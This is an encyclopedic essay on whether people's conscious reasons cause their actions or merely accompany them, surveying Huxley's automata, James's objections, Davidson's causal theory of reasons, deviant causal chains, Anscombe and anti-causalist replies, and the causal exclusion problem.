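# Epiphenomenalism about Conscious Reasons: Whether Stated Motives Cause Behaviour or Merely Accompany It

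## What does it mean to say that reasons are idle?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) defines epiphenomenalism as the view that events in the brain cause mental events, but mental events cause nothing physical. This definition covers pains and tastes as well as beliefs and desires. More generally, an epiphenomenon is something that a process causes but that does not affect its course. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism*, doctors in the late nineteenth century used the word for a symptom that accompanies a disease without contributing to it.

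People say that they moved house for the schools, or gave up meat for the sake of the animals. Epiphenomenalism about conscious reasons is the view that such reasons, or people's awareness of them, accompany the behaviour without causing it. That description covers several different claims, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

### Four claims about one walk

Ana walks to work. When a friend asks why, she says that she does it for the exercise. Someone who thinks her reason is idle could mean any of these:

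1. Only the physical properties of Ana's brain states matter. Her desire for exercise does nothing as a desire.
2. The desire works, but Ana's being conscious of it adds nothing.
3. Ana is wrong about the cause. She walks to avoid a colleague who takes the bus.
4. "For the exercise" was never a claim about causes in the first place.

Most philosophers today think that each desire is, or depends on, some state of the brain, and brain states clearly cause behaviour. A desire could still do nothing "as a desire" if its content played no part in what it caused. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. A soprano sings the word "freedom" on a high C and shatters a nearby window. The word had a meaning, but only the pitch and loudness of her singing mattered to the breakage, and a nonsense syllable sung the same way would also have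 broken the window. According to claim (1), the content of Ana's desire is likewise irrelevant to what the desire causes. Philosophers call this view property epiphenomenalism, because it allows mental events to be causes and denies only that their mental properties contribute to their effects. The older and stronger version, event epiphenomenalism, holds that mental events cause nothing.

On claim (2), the desire does cause behaviour, but the person's consciousness of it does not. Mathieson (2024), in *Consciousness, Causation, and Confusion*, criticises researchers on both sides for conflating the two. The sentence "a conscious intention caused the act" can mean either that an intention the person happened to be conscious of caused it, or that the person's consciousness of the intention caused it. Mathieson argues that unconscious intentions can also cause behaviour, so showing that an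 intention caused an act leaves open whether being conscious of the intention contributed.

If Ana walks to avoid her colleague, a desire still causes her to walk, and she has simply named the wrong one. This kind of mistake presupposes that some reason is at work, so it does not show that reasons in general are idle, although people who collect such examples sometimes present them as evidence that they are.

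Under claim (4), Ana's answer does not compete with claims about what caused her to act. Her friend wanted to know what she sees in walking, and she told him. Philosophers have long disputed whether such an answer can explain an act without naming a cause. The usual point of reference is Donald Davidson's 1963 defence of the causal reading.

Any one of the four can be true while the other three are false. Suppose that Ana means her answer causally and that the brain state behind the walk is her desire for exercise, but that what the desire is for matters no more than the word in the soprano's song. Then she has picked out the right state and the colleague is irrelevant, but the desire does nothing as a desire. Suppose instead that she walks because it is a desire for exercise, and that she would have gone just as reliably without noticing it. Then only her awareness is idle. In a third case,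 the desire to avoid the colleague causes the walk, as a desire, and exercise is just what she tells people. Finally, suppose that the desire for exercise moves her, that noticing it helps because it leads her to set her alarm earlier, and that she has no wish to avoid her colleague. It could still be that her answer told the friend what she sees in walking and made no claim about what causes her to walk.

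### Three kinds of reason

"Reason" is itself a slippery word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates three uses of it:

- A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action.
- A motivating reason is the consideration in the light of which someone acts, whether or not it is true or good.
- An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why someone acted, including facts the person knows nothing of.

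Othello's killing of Desdemona shows how normative, motivating and explanatory reasons can differ. He kills her because Iago has led him to believe that she has been unfaithful. She has not, so he has no normative reason to kill her (leaving aside whether infidelity could ever favour murder). His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity, which he broods on and would cite. But her infidelity cannot explain the killing, because it never happened. The fact that he believes in it does, although he deliberates only about what he thinks she has done and never about his own beliefs.

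A fourth useful term is stated reason, meaning the reason that a person or an AI model gives, in speech or writing, for what they do. "For the exercise" is Ana's stated reason. It may well be a normative reason too, since walking is good for her, but neither fact makes it her motivating reason. The same encyclopedia entry describes a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a sugar tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but that isn't why she acted. If claim (3) is true, Ana is in a similar position, except that she is sincere.

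A person can have two reasons for doing something and act on only one. Somebody who vacuums early in the morning may know that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. They may be vacuuming only for the first reason, only for the second, or for both. So we could not tell from a complete list of the considerations someone accepts which of them they act on.

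Strictly, a motivating reason is a consideration, such as that walking gives Ana exercise, and a consideration is not a mental state or event. The entry therefore doesn't count desires, goals and emotions as motivating reasons, though it grants that they motivate people. When philosophers ask whether Ana's reason causes her to walk, they usually mean to ask whether her having the reason does, where having it consists of wanting exercise and believing that walking will provide it.

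### Two kinds of consciousness

Claim (2) is that Ana's being conscious of her desire adds nothing, and "conscious" has at least two meanings here. Philosophers still use the names Block gave them in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. Access consciousness is a state's being available to guide speech, reasoning and action.

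The two usually occur together, but one may occur without the other. In an example Mathieson adapts from Block, someone absorbed in writing suddenly realises that a leaf-blower is roaring outside and has been for some time. Plausibly, the noise was part of the writer's experience all along, so the writer was phenomenally conscious of it. Before noticing it, though, the writer could not have mentioned it or decided to close the window because of it.

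Block worried that people argue from one kind of consciousness to the other without noticing. His main case is blindsight. Damage to the primary visual cortex leaves some patients with a blind area in their field of vision. They report seeing nothing there, yet some can tell a vertical line from a horizontal one when an experimenter presses them to guess. They do not use this information spontaneously. In a much-repeated description, which Block notes is somewhat idealised, a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in the blind area. These patients lack both experience of the stimulus and access to it, and access consists in information guiding action. The case therefore does not show that conscious experience is what allows information to guide action.

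In Ana's case, "her awareness adds nothing" could mean two things. The first is that what it feels like to want exercise, perhaps a restlessness in the legs, has no effect on her walking. The second is that her ability to report the desire and plan around it has no effect on her walking. The second claim is much easier to test, since experimenters can ask people what they want and get them to reason about it. It is also quite surprising, because it implies that Ana would act no differently if she could neither mention the desire nor plan around it.

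Mathieson thinks the distinction between access and phenomenal consciousness is useful but can mislead. If theorists define access consciousness by what it does and phenomenal consciousness solely by how it feels, then feeling looks idle before anyone has produced evidence that it is. Pain seems to be a counterexample, since it typically makes people avoid things, and they seem to avoid them because of how it feels. This doesn't refute epiphenomenalists, who explain the same regularity differently, but it does mean that they need to argue that feeling is idle rather than assume it by definition.

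### Chains and common causes

Epiphenomenalism about reasons is a claim about causal structure. In a causal chain, circumstances cause the reason, and the reason causes the act. Ana gets a poor report from her doctor, the report makes her want exercise, and that desire makes her go for a walk. In the common-cause structure that the epiphenomenalist proposes, one earlier event causes both the reason and the act, and the reason does not affect the act. When Ana reads the report, an event in her brain causes her desire for exercise and, by a separate route, her walking. If someone could remove the desire and leave everything else as it was, she would walk anyway.

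Both structures begin with something that happens before the reason. A mental state can still be a cause if earlier brain activity caused it, because causes can themselves have causes. Mathieson finds the mistake of inferring otherwise in print more than once. The two structures differ in whether the reason has any causal influence on the act.

A person who touches a hot stove can pull the hand away before feeling any pain, so the burn must be a common cause that produces the withdrawal and the pain separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epiphenomenalism points out that this shows pain is not needed for the withdrawal, but not that pain never causes anyone to pull away. Epiphenomenalists suspect that slower, more deliberate cases have the same structure, and that nobody notices because the feeling in those cases arrives in time to look like the cause.

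One event can regularly precede another without causing it. A falling barometer regularly precedes a storm, for example, but low atmospheric pressure causes both. Similarly, Ana's wish for exercise could precede her walk on a thousand mornings in a row whether the wish caused the walk or something else caused both, so a diary of those mornings could not show which was true.

It does not help to add that Ana would not have walked if she had not wanted the exercise, because that can also be true if the wish and the walk have a common cause. If only one kind of brain event ever produces the wish, then without the wish that event did not happen, and neither did the walk. In the same sense, the storm would not have come if the barometer had not fallen. Mathieson recommends thinking of a cause as something that makes a difference to whether the effect occurs. This seems right, but the result depends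 on how one imagines the cause away. If the pressure had stayed high, there would have been no falling needle and no storm, but if someone had jammed the needle while the pressure dropped, the storm would still have come.

Jamming the needle is an intervention, which means changing one factor while holding the others fixed to see whether the outcome changes. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a version of the barometer example in which an experimenter sets the dial using a randomising device. The correlation between dial and storm then disappears. If it had persisted, that would have been a sign that the reading was a cause of the weather.

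The experiment uses a randomising device because an intervention has to be what the literature calls surgical, meaning that it can change the outcome only through the factor being tested. If the experimenter watched the sky and set the dial to match, the dial and the storm would still be correlated, but this would not show whether the dial affects the storm. A drug trial can fail in a different way if being given a pill cheers patients up and cheerfulness helps them recover, because recovery will then follow the pill even when the drug is useless.

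How much could interventions reveal about Ana? It depends on which claim is in question.

The colleague's influence is easy to test. If he leaves the company and Ana starts taking the bus the following week, he was a good part of why she walked. If she keeps walking, exercise is more likely to be the reason, but this isn't certain, because she may have had both reasons and either could have been enough. One could also persuade her that the walk is too short to do her any good, but this test is less precise than it sounds, because the news might discourage her about everything else as well.

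To test whether Ana's awareness of her desire for exercise affects whether she walks, a researcher would have to change the awareness without changing the desire. Mathieson concedes that consciousness may be extremely hard to alter without altering other things that affect behaviour. Asking Ana to reflect on why she walks will make her more conscious of wanting exercise, but it may well also make her want it more.

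Claim (1) is difficult to test in principle, not just in practice. The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, whose argument is summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epiphenomenalism, start with an experiment on long-tailed mice, which have long-tailed offspring. Cutting off the parents' tails tests whether those tails are responsible. The parents' genes stay the same and the offspring's tails are still long, so the genes were the common cause. The same test can't be run on Ana's desire and the brain state that realises it, that is, the state that makes it true that she has the desire. Nobody can remove the desire while leaving that state unchanged, because for Ana, having the desire amounts to having that state. Shapiro and Sober conclude that it makes no sense to demand that the desire have an effect beyond those of the brain state. Their critics reply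 that there are other grounds for denying that mental properties have effects, and the encyclopedia entry adds that answering one objection to mental causes is not yet a reason to believe in them. Either way, an experiment like the one on mice cannot settle the question.

A further reason experiments can't settle claim (4) is that it is about what people are doing when they give reasons. An experiment could show precisely what moved Ana's legs without showing whether her answer to her friend was about that cause.

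### Huxley's frogs and James's objection

The best-known statement of epiphenomenalism is a lecture by the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (1874). Huxley agreed with Descartes that animals are machines, but rejected his claim that they lack consciousness. He held that animals have feelings, but that these feelings do not cause their behaviour.

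Huxley's evidence came largely from frogs. Cutting a frog's spinal cord in the middle of the back disconnects the rear of its body from the brain. If a little acid is then put on the skin behind the cut, the frog lifts the foot on that side and rubs the acid off. If that leg is held still, the frog eventually uses the other one. Huxley inferred that the frog doesn't feel the acid, because human patients with similar injuries feel nothing below the break. A frog that has lost only the front part of its brain swims when thrown into water. On a hand that slowly tilts, it shifts its feet and climbs carefully over the edge until it is sitting on the back of the hand. Left alone, it sits still and will starve because it doesn't feed itself.

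Huxley concluded that there was no evidence that an animal's consciousness ever acts on its body. He compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which accompanies the engine's work without influencing its machinery. In his example of a greyhound chasing a hare, the dog's desire and its running have a common cause. Light from the hare strikes the dog's eyes and affects its brain, which sets the dog running and also gives it a desire to catch the hare. The desire is real, and the dog is free in Huxley's sense because nothing prevents it from doing what it desires, but the desire does not help cause the chase.

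Huxley thought the argument held equally for people. His example was a French sergeant whose skull was fractured by a bullet at the battle of Bazeilles. Every few weeks afterwards, the sergeant fell into a strange state that lasted fifteen to thirty hours. Pins and electric shocks caused him no visible pain, and he drank vinegar as readily as water. Yet in this state he wrote to his general recommending himself for a medal, citing his good conduct and courage. Once, his doctor pulled away sheet after sheet of paper as he wrote, until only his signature was left on an otherwise blank page. The sergeant then went back over the page as if reading it, and put in corrections where the missing words would have been. Huxley admitted that nobody could prove whether the sergeant was conscious in this state. He still concluded that human beings are "conscious automata", and that the feeling of willing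 an act is a symbol of the brain state that causes the act.

The frog experiments show at most that movements which look purposeful can occur without consciousness, just as the hot stove example shows that a hand can withdraw without pain. They do not show that consciousness is idle in the animals that have it. Removing the front of a frog's brain removes a lot of nervous tissue as well as any consciousness that depends on it, so we cannot isolate the contribution of consciousness by looking at what the frog can still do or at what it can no longer do, such as feed itself. Huxley also did not distinguish a desire from the consciousness of it. His "volition" is by definition a state of consciousness, so his argument does not address the possibility that Ana's desire moves her but her awareness of it does not.

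The psychologist William James gave the doctrine its modern name and spent years arguing against it. As a medical student in 1869 he had started an essay in its favour, but he gave it up when he realised he had no proof. His 1879 article *Are We Automata?* likened consciousness, on Huxley's theory, to a ship's passenger whom the crew forbid to touch the helm. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), he used the word "epiphenomenon" for a mind that is present at the brain's work only as "an inert spectator". He replied to Huxley's argument from frogs that arguments from continuity run in both directions. Huxley reasoned that because a spinal cord acts intelligently without consciousness, a brain might do the same, while other writers had reasoned that because a brain's intelligence owes something to consciousness, a spinal cord must have a little consciousness too. James also argued from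 evolution that consciousness looks like an organ that developed because it was useful, and that it could not be useful without having effects.

James also argued, crediting the philosopher Shadworth Hodgson, that if feelings and thoughts have no effects on the nerves, they have none on one another either. Good news would not cause joy, and awareness of an argument's premises would not cause belief in its conclusion. Suppose Ana thinks "I sit all day and walking would do me good, so I'll walk". On the automaton theory, one brain event produces the next, and each brings its own thought with it. The thoughts come in a sensible order, but the thought about sitting all day does not cause the decision to walk.

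## Must a reason be a cause to explain an action?

Most philosophers of action in the 1950s thought that a reason could explain an action without causing it. On their view, Ana's wish for exercise can explain why she walks because it makes sense of her walking, which is different from naming a cause. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that a reason must cause an action to explain it. If he was right, epiphenomenalism implies that nobody has ever acted for a reason.

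### Reasons as patterns

Several of these philosophers wrote for a series of short monographs that Davidson later nicknamed the "small red books". Sandis (2015), in *One Fell Swoop*, describes the writers as broadly Wittgensteinian and suspicious of attempts to explain human conduct on the model of natural science. One of them, Peter Winch, thought that acting on a reason is like following a rule. On this view, we have to learn the norms that people in another society live by to understand why they act as they do.

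A. I. Melden gave the example of a driver who raises his arm as he nears a turn. An onlooker who knew nothing about hand signals would be puzzled. Once she learns that he is signalling, she can understand the raised arm as part of a practice. She has not learned of any event inside the driver that made his arm go up, and Melden thought such an event was irrelevant to what she wanted to know.

Philosophers who denied that reasons are causes did not have to deny that behaviour has causes. R. S. Peters, for instance, accepted causal explanations of behaviour but denied that a person's own reasons were among the causes. Melden and others defended this denial with what philosophers now call the logical connection argument. A cause and its effect must be distinct, so it must be possible to understand each without mentioning the other. We can understand the striking of a match without mentioning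 the flame that follows, and the flame without mentioning the striking. But nobody can say what it is to will to raise one's arm without mentioning the raising of an arm, so Melden concluded that the willing could not cause the raising. If the argument works, it should apply to wishes and intentions too, since nobody can say what Ana's wish to walk is without mentioning walking.

### Davidson's argument

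Davidson's reply, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001), begins with an account of what a reason is. Someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, and believes that what they are doing is an action of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, moral principles, tastes and passing fancies. Davidson called the attitude and the belief together the primary reason. Ana's primary reason would be that she wants exercise and believes that walking will provide it. Davidson called explaining an act by a primary reason "rationalization", without the usual suggestion that the person made the reason up afterwards.

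A primary reason explains an act only under some descriptions of it. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. He counts this as one act with four descriptions. His wish to turn on the light explains why he flipped the switch, but it was not his reason for alerting the prowler.

Many anti-causalists could agree so far, as Kietzmann (2022) notes in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, but they disagree with causalists about the next step. Suppose a man exercises, wants to lose weight and thinks exercise will help. All this could be true even if he exercises only because he enjoys the company at the gym. Something more is needed for it to be true that he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight. Davidson's answer was that his desire and belief must cause him to exercise.

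The wider pattern of a driver's beliefs and circumstances can show that he had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason. He may be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal and know how to do it, yet raise his arm to wave to a friend. Davidson took this point from Carl Hempel, who had argued that showing an act to be appropriate does not explain why it happened.

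In one of Davidson's examples, a man poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to get him out of the way. Either motive would make sense of the poisoning, and the poisoner may mistakenly think he is acting out of mercy. Davidson's theory easily explains this mistake. The poisoner has named the wrong cause, as Ana has if she really walks to avoid her colleague.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the alternatives are. Kietzmann describes it as a challenge to anti-causalists to find a better way of distinguishing the reason someone acts on from the reasons they merely have. Davidson also had to show that nothing rules out the causal answer, and he spends most of his article replying to objections.

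Davidson replied to the logical connection argument that logical connections depend on how we describe events, whereas one event causes another however we describe them. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true as a matter of logic, but the fire still had a cause. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré had objected that causes imply general laws, while saying that a man acted because someone threatened him does not imply that he would do the same again. Davidson answered that a causal claim requires only that some law cover the two events under some description. Suppose one newspaper reports a hurricane on page 5, and another reports on page 13 the catastrophe that it caused. The hurricane caused the catastrophe, but no law connects page-5 events with page-13 events. The law behind Ana's walk might likewise be a law of neurology or physics that is not stated in terms of reasons.

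A further objection was that people usually know their own reasons without any evidence, and that nobody can know a cause in that way. Davidson replied that we can know that one thing caused another without inferring it from similar cases. As Speaks (2004) observes in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, this reply does not explain how people could know the causes of their own acts without evidence. At most, it rebuts an argument that they couldn't.

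Sandis thinks Davidson was right to reject the logical connection argument, because it is hard to show that a logical connection excludes a causal one. But he thinks Davidson was too quick to dismiss the older writers' positive idea that reasons explain acts through relations that aren't causal. Still, Sandis finds it indisputable that a reason can make an act intelligible without being why the person did it, and accepts that anti-causalists have to say what the difference is.

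### What epiphenomenalism would take away

Suppose that Davidson was right, and that one brain event gives Ana her wish for exercise and separately starts her walking. She wants exercise and believes that walking will provide it, but it would still be false that she walks because she wants exercise. If every human action had this common-cause structure, people would have reasons and would often do what those reasons favoured, but nobody would ever act *for* a reason. On the older view this does not follow, because a wish does not have to cause an action to explain it.

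This threat comes from the claim that mental events cause nothing. The claim that only awareness has no effects is much less threatening, since a desire can cause an act whether or not the person notices it. Davidson held that every mental event is also a physical event, a position he called anomalous monism. On this view reasons can be causes, although critics doubt that they can cause actions by virtue of being reasons.

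### The climber who lets go

In "Freedom to Act" (1973), Davidson described a problem case for his own theory. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could do this by loosening his hold. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. He never chose to let go and did not do so intentionally. Yet he had a pro attitude and a matching belief, and they caused what they gave him a reason to do.

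Philosophers say such cases involve a deviant causal chain, in which the right mental states cause the right result in the wrong way. The chain can also go wrong outside the person's body. In an example from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses by a mile, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. To exclude such cases, David Armstrong required that events unfold roughly as the agent had reasoned they would. Davidson was unsure whether this would deal with the pigs, and thought the climber was a harder case because the chain goes wrong between the climber's thought and his hands. Adding that the want and belief must first cause a desire to loosen his hold does not help, because that desire could unnerve him too. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an act if they are to be the reasons for it.

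Speaks mentions a later suggestion by some causalists that, in simple movements, the right kind of causation may be a matter of continued guidance. Someone who lets go on purpose can adjust or stop, whereas the climber is not controlling his fingers as they slip. This seems to be the difference, but a causalist must then explain guidance without assuming that the person is already acting for a reason. A more modest reply is that philosophers need only say that the right kind of causation exists and can leave scientists to describe it. Speaks asks whether this would leave Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. The question is fair, since Davidson had complained that they could not account for the word.

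The climber example shows that a reason can cause the very act it favours without being the reason for which the person acts. It does not show that reasons can explain acts without causing them. Brewer (1995), in *Mental causation*, says that the reason-giving relation is causally irrelevant in this case. The content of the climber's wish matters, since a wish for a cup of tea would not have unnerved him, but it makes no difference that the wish counts in favour of letting go. In the soprano's case, by contrast, the meaning of the word makes no difference to the window.

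The example also shows a limit on what an intervention can establish. If someone could remove the climber's wish and leave everything else unchanged, his hold would not loosen, so the wish would pass the test for being a cause. An experiment showing that a desire affects what people do therefore leaves open whether they act for the sake of what they desire.

### Anscombe's question

Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) was one of Davidson's targets, thought deviant causal chains showed that the whole causal approach was mistaken. According to Singh's *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, she held that no causal connection could be the right one. However much we learned about what caused an act, we could still ask whether the person did it for the sake of the end.

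Anscombe held that an act is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. The question does not apply if the person can honestly reply, "I didn't know I was doing that". In Singh's example, a gardener is spraying his lawn with grass killer that he takes for weedkiller. He can say why he is spraying the lawn, but not why he is spraying it with grass killer. The question also does not apply to involuntary movements, such as the jerk the body sometimes gives on falling asleep, or if the answer merely gives evidence that the person will do something, or names a cause. The cause may be mental, which for Anscombe means whatever the person saw, felt or thought that led up to the act. The climber can report a mental cause, but he can't say what he was letting go *for*.

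In Anscombe's best-known example, a man moves his arm to operate a pump, operates the pump to replenish a house's water supply, and replenishes the supply to poison the people who live there. Each step is the answer to the question "Why?" about the step before it. On Singh's reading, these purposes are part of the structure of what the man is doing, rather than separate events that precede and trigger the arm movement. The act has that structure because he understands it that way. Singh compares this to Aristotle's formal cause, which makes something the kind of thing it is. If reasons are part of the act, they cannot produce it through the wrong causal chain, although Singh notes an argument by Paul (2011) that similar deviant cases arise for formal causes.

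This gives Anscombe an answer to Davidson's challenge. The reason someone acts on is the one that is part of their own understanding of what they are doing, and the others are reasons they merely have. The answer works well for people who understand themselves, but it implies that the poisoner cannot be wrong about why he is poisoning Charles. Singh points out that Anscombe denied that people can have a reason "if only they knew it", even if psychoanalysis later persuades them to accept one. Anscombe could allow that the wish to avoid a colleague is an unnoticed mental cause of Ana's walking, but Ana's reason would still be exercise. That is hard to believe if Ana starts taking the bus as soon as the colleague leaves.

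Kietzmann raises the same difficulty with the example of Adrian, who gives money to his friend Betty and sincerely thinks he is doing it to help her, when in fact he wants to appear generous. To deal with such cases, Kietzmann draws on the later work of the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in which the reason someone acts on is the one that best fits both their own account and what we know of their character and the rest of their life. Usually we can just ask them. When the person's account does not fit, others may come to understand the act better than the person does, and may persuade the person of this. On von Wright's view, Adrian would then have connected his act with his motives in a new way, rather than discovered a hidden cause.

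Kietzmann argues that nobody looks for causes when interpreting people in this way, and that Davidson's own theory of interpretation makes no use of them. But if Adrian gives money only when someone is watching, an interpreter would treat that as a sign of vanity, and it is also evidence about what his giving depends on. Besides, how we decide which reason someone acted on is a separate question from what makes the answer true. A doctor can recognise measles from the rash, even though having measles means being infected with the virus.

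### Acting for a purpose

Other anti-causalists answer Davidson by appealing to purposes. *Why are people often rational?*, by Capraru, illustrates their position with Amelie, who has two good reasons to travel to Chicago, meeting Carol and meeting Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. George Wilson and Scott Sehon hold that meeting Carol is her reason because she travels *in order to* meet Carol, and that facts about what an act is for do not reduce to facts about its causes. Carl Ginet appeals instead to the intention that accompanies the act. Amelie intends to meet Carol by travelling to Chicago and has no such intention about Steve. In Ginet's view, this is enough to make meeting Carol the reason she goes, whether or not the intention causes her to go.

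Capraru accepts both as plausible answers to Davidson's challenge. The appeal to purpose gives the right result about Amelie, but "in order to meet Carol" is very close to the "because" that needed explaining. Someone who doubts that there are facts about purposes over and above causes will not learn much from it. Ginet does better because he names a further fact about Amelie that distinguishes Carol from Steve. However, an epiphenomenalist could accept his account, since it would also hold if a single brain event produced both the journey and the intention, and the intention had no effect on the journey.

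Megan Fritts has tried to draw the distinction by asking what would have happened otherwise. On her account, Amelie is travelling to meet Carol if she would not be travelling unless she were meeting Carol. Capraru replies with the example of a trip to the supermarket. He goes for the avocados, which are discounted on Thursdays. He is also low on yogurt, but this never crosses his mind. If he had heard that there was no discount, he would have checked his shopping list, seen the yogurt and gone anyway. The avocados were his only reason for going, even though he would have gone without that reason. Simple counterfactual accounts of causation have the same trouble with backup causes, so the example does little to support causalists.

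### Are reasons mental states?

Jonathan Dancy objects to Davidson's view that primary reasons are mental states, which philosophers call psychologism. Dancy argues that it must be possible to act for a good reason, so a motivating reason has to be the kind of thing that can count in favour of an act. The fact that walking will keep Ana healthy counts in favour of her walking. Her mental state of believing this is not a fact about walking and does not count in favour of it. If psychologism were true, Dancy argues, nobody could ever act on a consideration that really favours the act.

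A defender of psychologism might say that reasons are facts *about* mental states, such as the fact that Ana believes walking is healthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on reasons for action grants that people sometimes act on such facts. A man might go to his doctor because he is convinced that the security services are pursuing him, taking this conviction as a sign that he is ill. But this is unusual, and most people who think someone is pursuing them respond to the pursuer. Another defence is that a mental state can correspond to a good reason without being identical to it.

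Psychologism is now a minority view, and its two main rivals differ over cases in which someone acts on a false belief. Factualists hold that motivating reasons are facts, so they have to say that Othello, who kills Desdemona over an infidelity that never happened, acts on something that merely appeared to be a reason. Propositionalists hold that a motivating reason is a proposition, which may be false, so on their view Othello does have a reason. Critics of propositionalism find it inconsistent to say that someone's reason was that a shop was about to close but that the shop was going to stay open.

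Even if Dancy is right that reasons are considerations, this does not by itself tell us which consideration someone acted on. Amelie accepts that she could meet Carol in Chicago and could meet Steve there, and both are considerations in favour of going. Dancy also rejects Davidson's argument for a causal answer, but his view of what reasons are is compatible with that answer. A causalist can agree that Amelie's reason is that Carol is in Chicago, and add that her belief that Carol is there causes her to go. According to a review of the collection *Reasons and Causes* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Alfred Mele defends causalism along these lines, holding that it could survive even if Davidson was wrong about what reasons are.

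### The concept and the fact

Davidson and his critics often argue about two questions at once: whether the idea of causation is part of the idea of acting for a reason, and whether causation is what in fact makes a reason the one that someone acts on. Someone could understand "Ana walks for the exercise" without thinking about causes, even if a causal connection is what makes it true, just as people understood the word "water" long before anyone knew that water was H₂O. Capraru calls a yes to the first question conceptual causalism and a yes to the second essential causalism. He also distinguishes a weaker claim, basic causalism, that reasons cause the acts done for them, whether or not this is what makes them the reasons.

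Capraru leaves conceptual causalism open and defends the other two. He argues that people's reasons are a fairly good guide to what they will do. If Amelie wants to see Carol and knows that Carol is in Chicago, she is more likely to go there than if she had no reason to. This is easy to understand if her reasons help cause her to go, but looks like an enormous coincidence if they don't. Sehon thinks that the causal histories of purposeful acts have nothing in common from the standpoint of physical science. Capraru replies that they may have something in common at the level of cognitive science, just as biologists can give a general account of natural selection that nobody could state in terms of physics.

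An anti-causalist could explain the match between reasons and acts by a common cause, and Capraru concedes that this would meet his challenge if anyone found such a cause. Huxley also proposed a common cause in the case of the greyhound and the hare. The argument from coincidence is therefore a problem for anti-causalists who don't explain why reasons and acts go together, but it does not refute epiphenomenalists, who can appeal to a common cause.

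Whether anti-causalism concedes epiphenomenalism depends on what the anti-causalist denies. Someone who denies only that causation is part of the concept of acting for a reason does not concede it. Capraru reads Wilson this way, as mainly opposing conceptual causalism and allowing that reasons may in fact be causes. Sehon seems to deny that reasons cause acts at all. He can still say that Amelie's purpose explains her journey, so he avoids the conclusion that nobody acts for a reason. But epiphenomenalists can also accept that reasons make sense of what people do. They deny only that reasons cause it, and Sehon seems to agree with them about that.

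Anscombe would reject the choice between cause and epiphenomenon, because an epiphenomenon is separate from the process it accompanies, and she did not think that the purpose in an act was separate from the act. Von Wright similarly distinguished the question of why a person's muscles moved, which calls for neural causes, from the question of why the person acted, which calls for reasons. This position is coherent about the purpose Ana has while she is walking, but less convincing about a wish she formed the night before, which could have faded by morning. If she would have stayed at home had the wish faded and everything else been the same, then the wish made a difference to whether she walked, which is enough to make it a cause in the interventionist sense. If she would have set out anyway, the wish had no influence on whether she left the house, though her purpose may still be what makes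 this a walk for exercise.

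## If brain events are enough, what can a reason add?

Suppose Davidson was right that Ana's wish for exercise has to cause her walk in order to explain it, and that the wish is an event in her brain. A physiologist could then in principle trace the walk back from her leg muscles to her motor nerves, and from there to activity in her brain, without mentioning exercise. The wish would be part of that account, since it is one of the brain events. But the fact that it is a wish for exercise might have no effect on her legs, just as the meaning of "freedom" had no effect on the soprano's window.

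### Three ways to end up with idle reasons

Most of the philosophers who worry about this are physicalists, and hardly any believe in souls. Physicalists hold that everything mental either is physical or depends on something physical. They come to the worry in at least three ways.

In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson accepted three principles that look inconsistent. The first is that some mental events cause physical events. The second is that wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers them, meaning a law without exceptions (though it may be a law about probabilities). The third is that no strict law covers events described in mental terms. He held the third because we have to interpret people as mostly reasonable to work out what they believe, and nothing in physics corresponds to that constraint. Davidson reconciled the principles by arguing that a decision can fall under a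 strict physical law if it also has a physical description. So every mental event that causes a physical event is itself physical. This view, anomalous monism, holds that there is only one kind of event, but that no strict laws govern events described in mental terms.

Critics objected that if causes work through strict laws, and strict laws involve only physical properties, then the fact that an event is a decision has nothing to do with what it causes. Davidson answered in 1993 that events cause what they cause however we describe them. On his view, asking whether a decision caused something as a mental event or as a physical one is like asking whether it did so as described in English or in German. Few found this satisfying. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem*, most philosophers think that causes have their effects because of some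 of their properties and not others. A heavy green pear, for example, tips the scales because it is heavy, not because it is green.

Ernest LePore and Barry Loewer tried to defend Davidson with a counterfactual. Gus decides to turn on the light and flips the switch. If his decision had not been a decision to turn on the light, he would not have flipped it, so the decision's content seems to matter. An objector can reply that if we take away the content and hold the decision's physical properties fixed, Gus flips the switch anyway. LePore and Loewer answered that the same test would make the physical properties causally irrelevant, since Gus would also flip the switch if he made the same decision with somewhat different physical properties. Louise Antony argued that Davidson could not give this answer, because if no strict laws govern the mental, we cannot say what a decision with different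 physical properties would have caused. Her objection relies on Davidson's demand for strict laws, so it is weaker against someone who lets rough laws support causal claims, such as "matches light when struck, other things being equal".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* compares two other defences, which differ over whether explanations by reasons are causal. Neil Campbell does not treat them as causal, and he separates them from physical explanations so thoroughly that the two no longer compete. Cynthia and Graham Macdonald think explanations by reasons pick out patterns of their own and can still be causal, as explanations in biology are.

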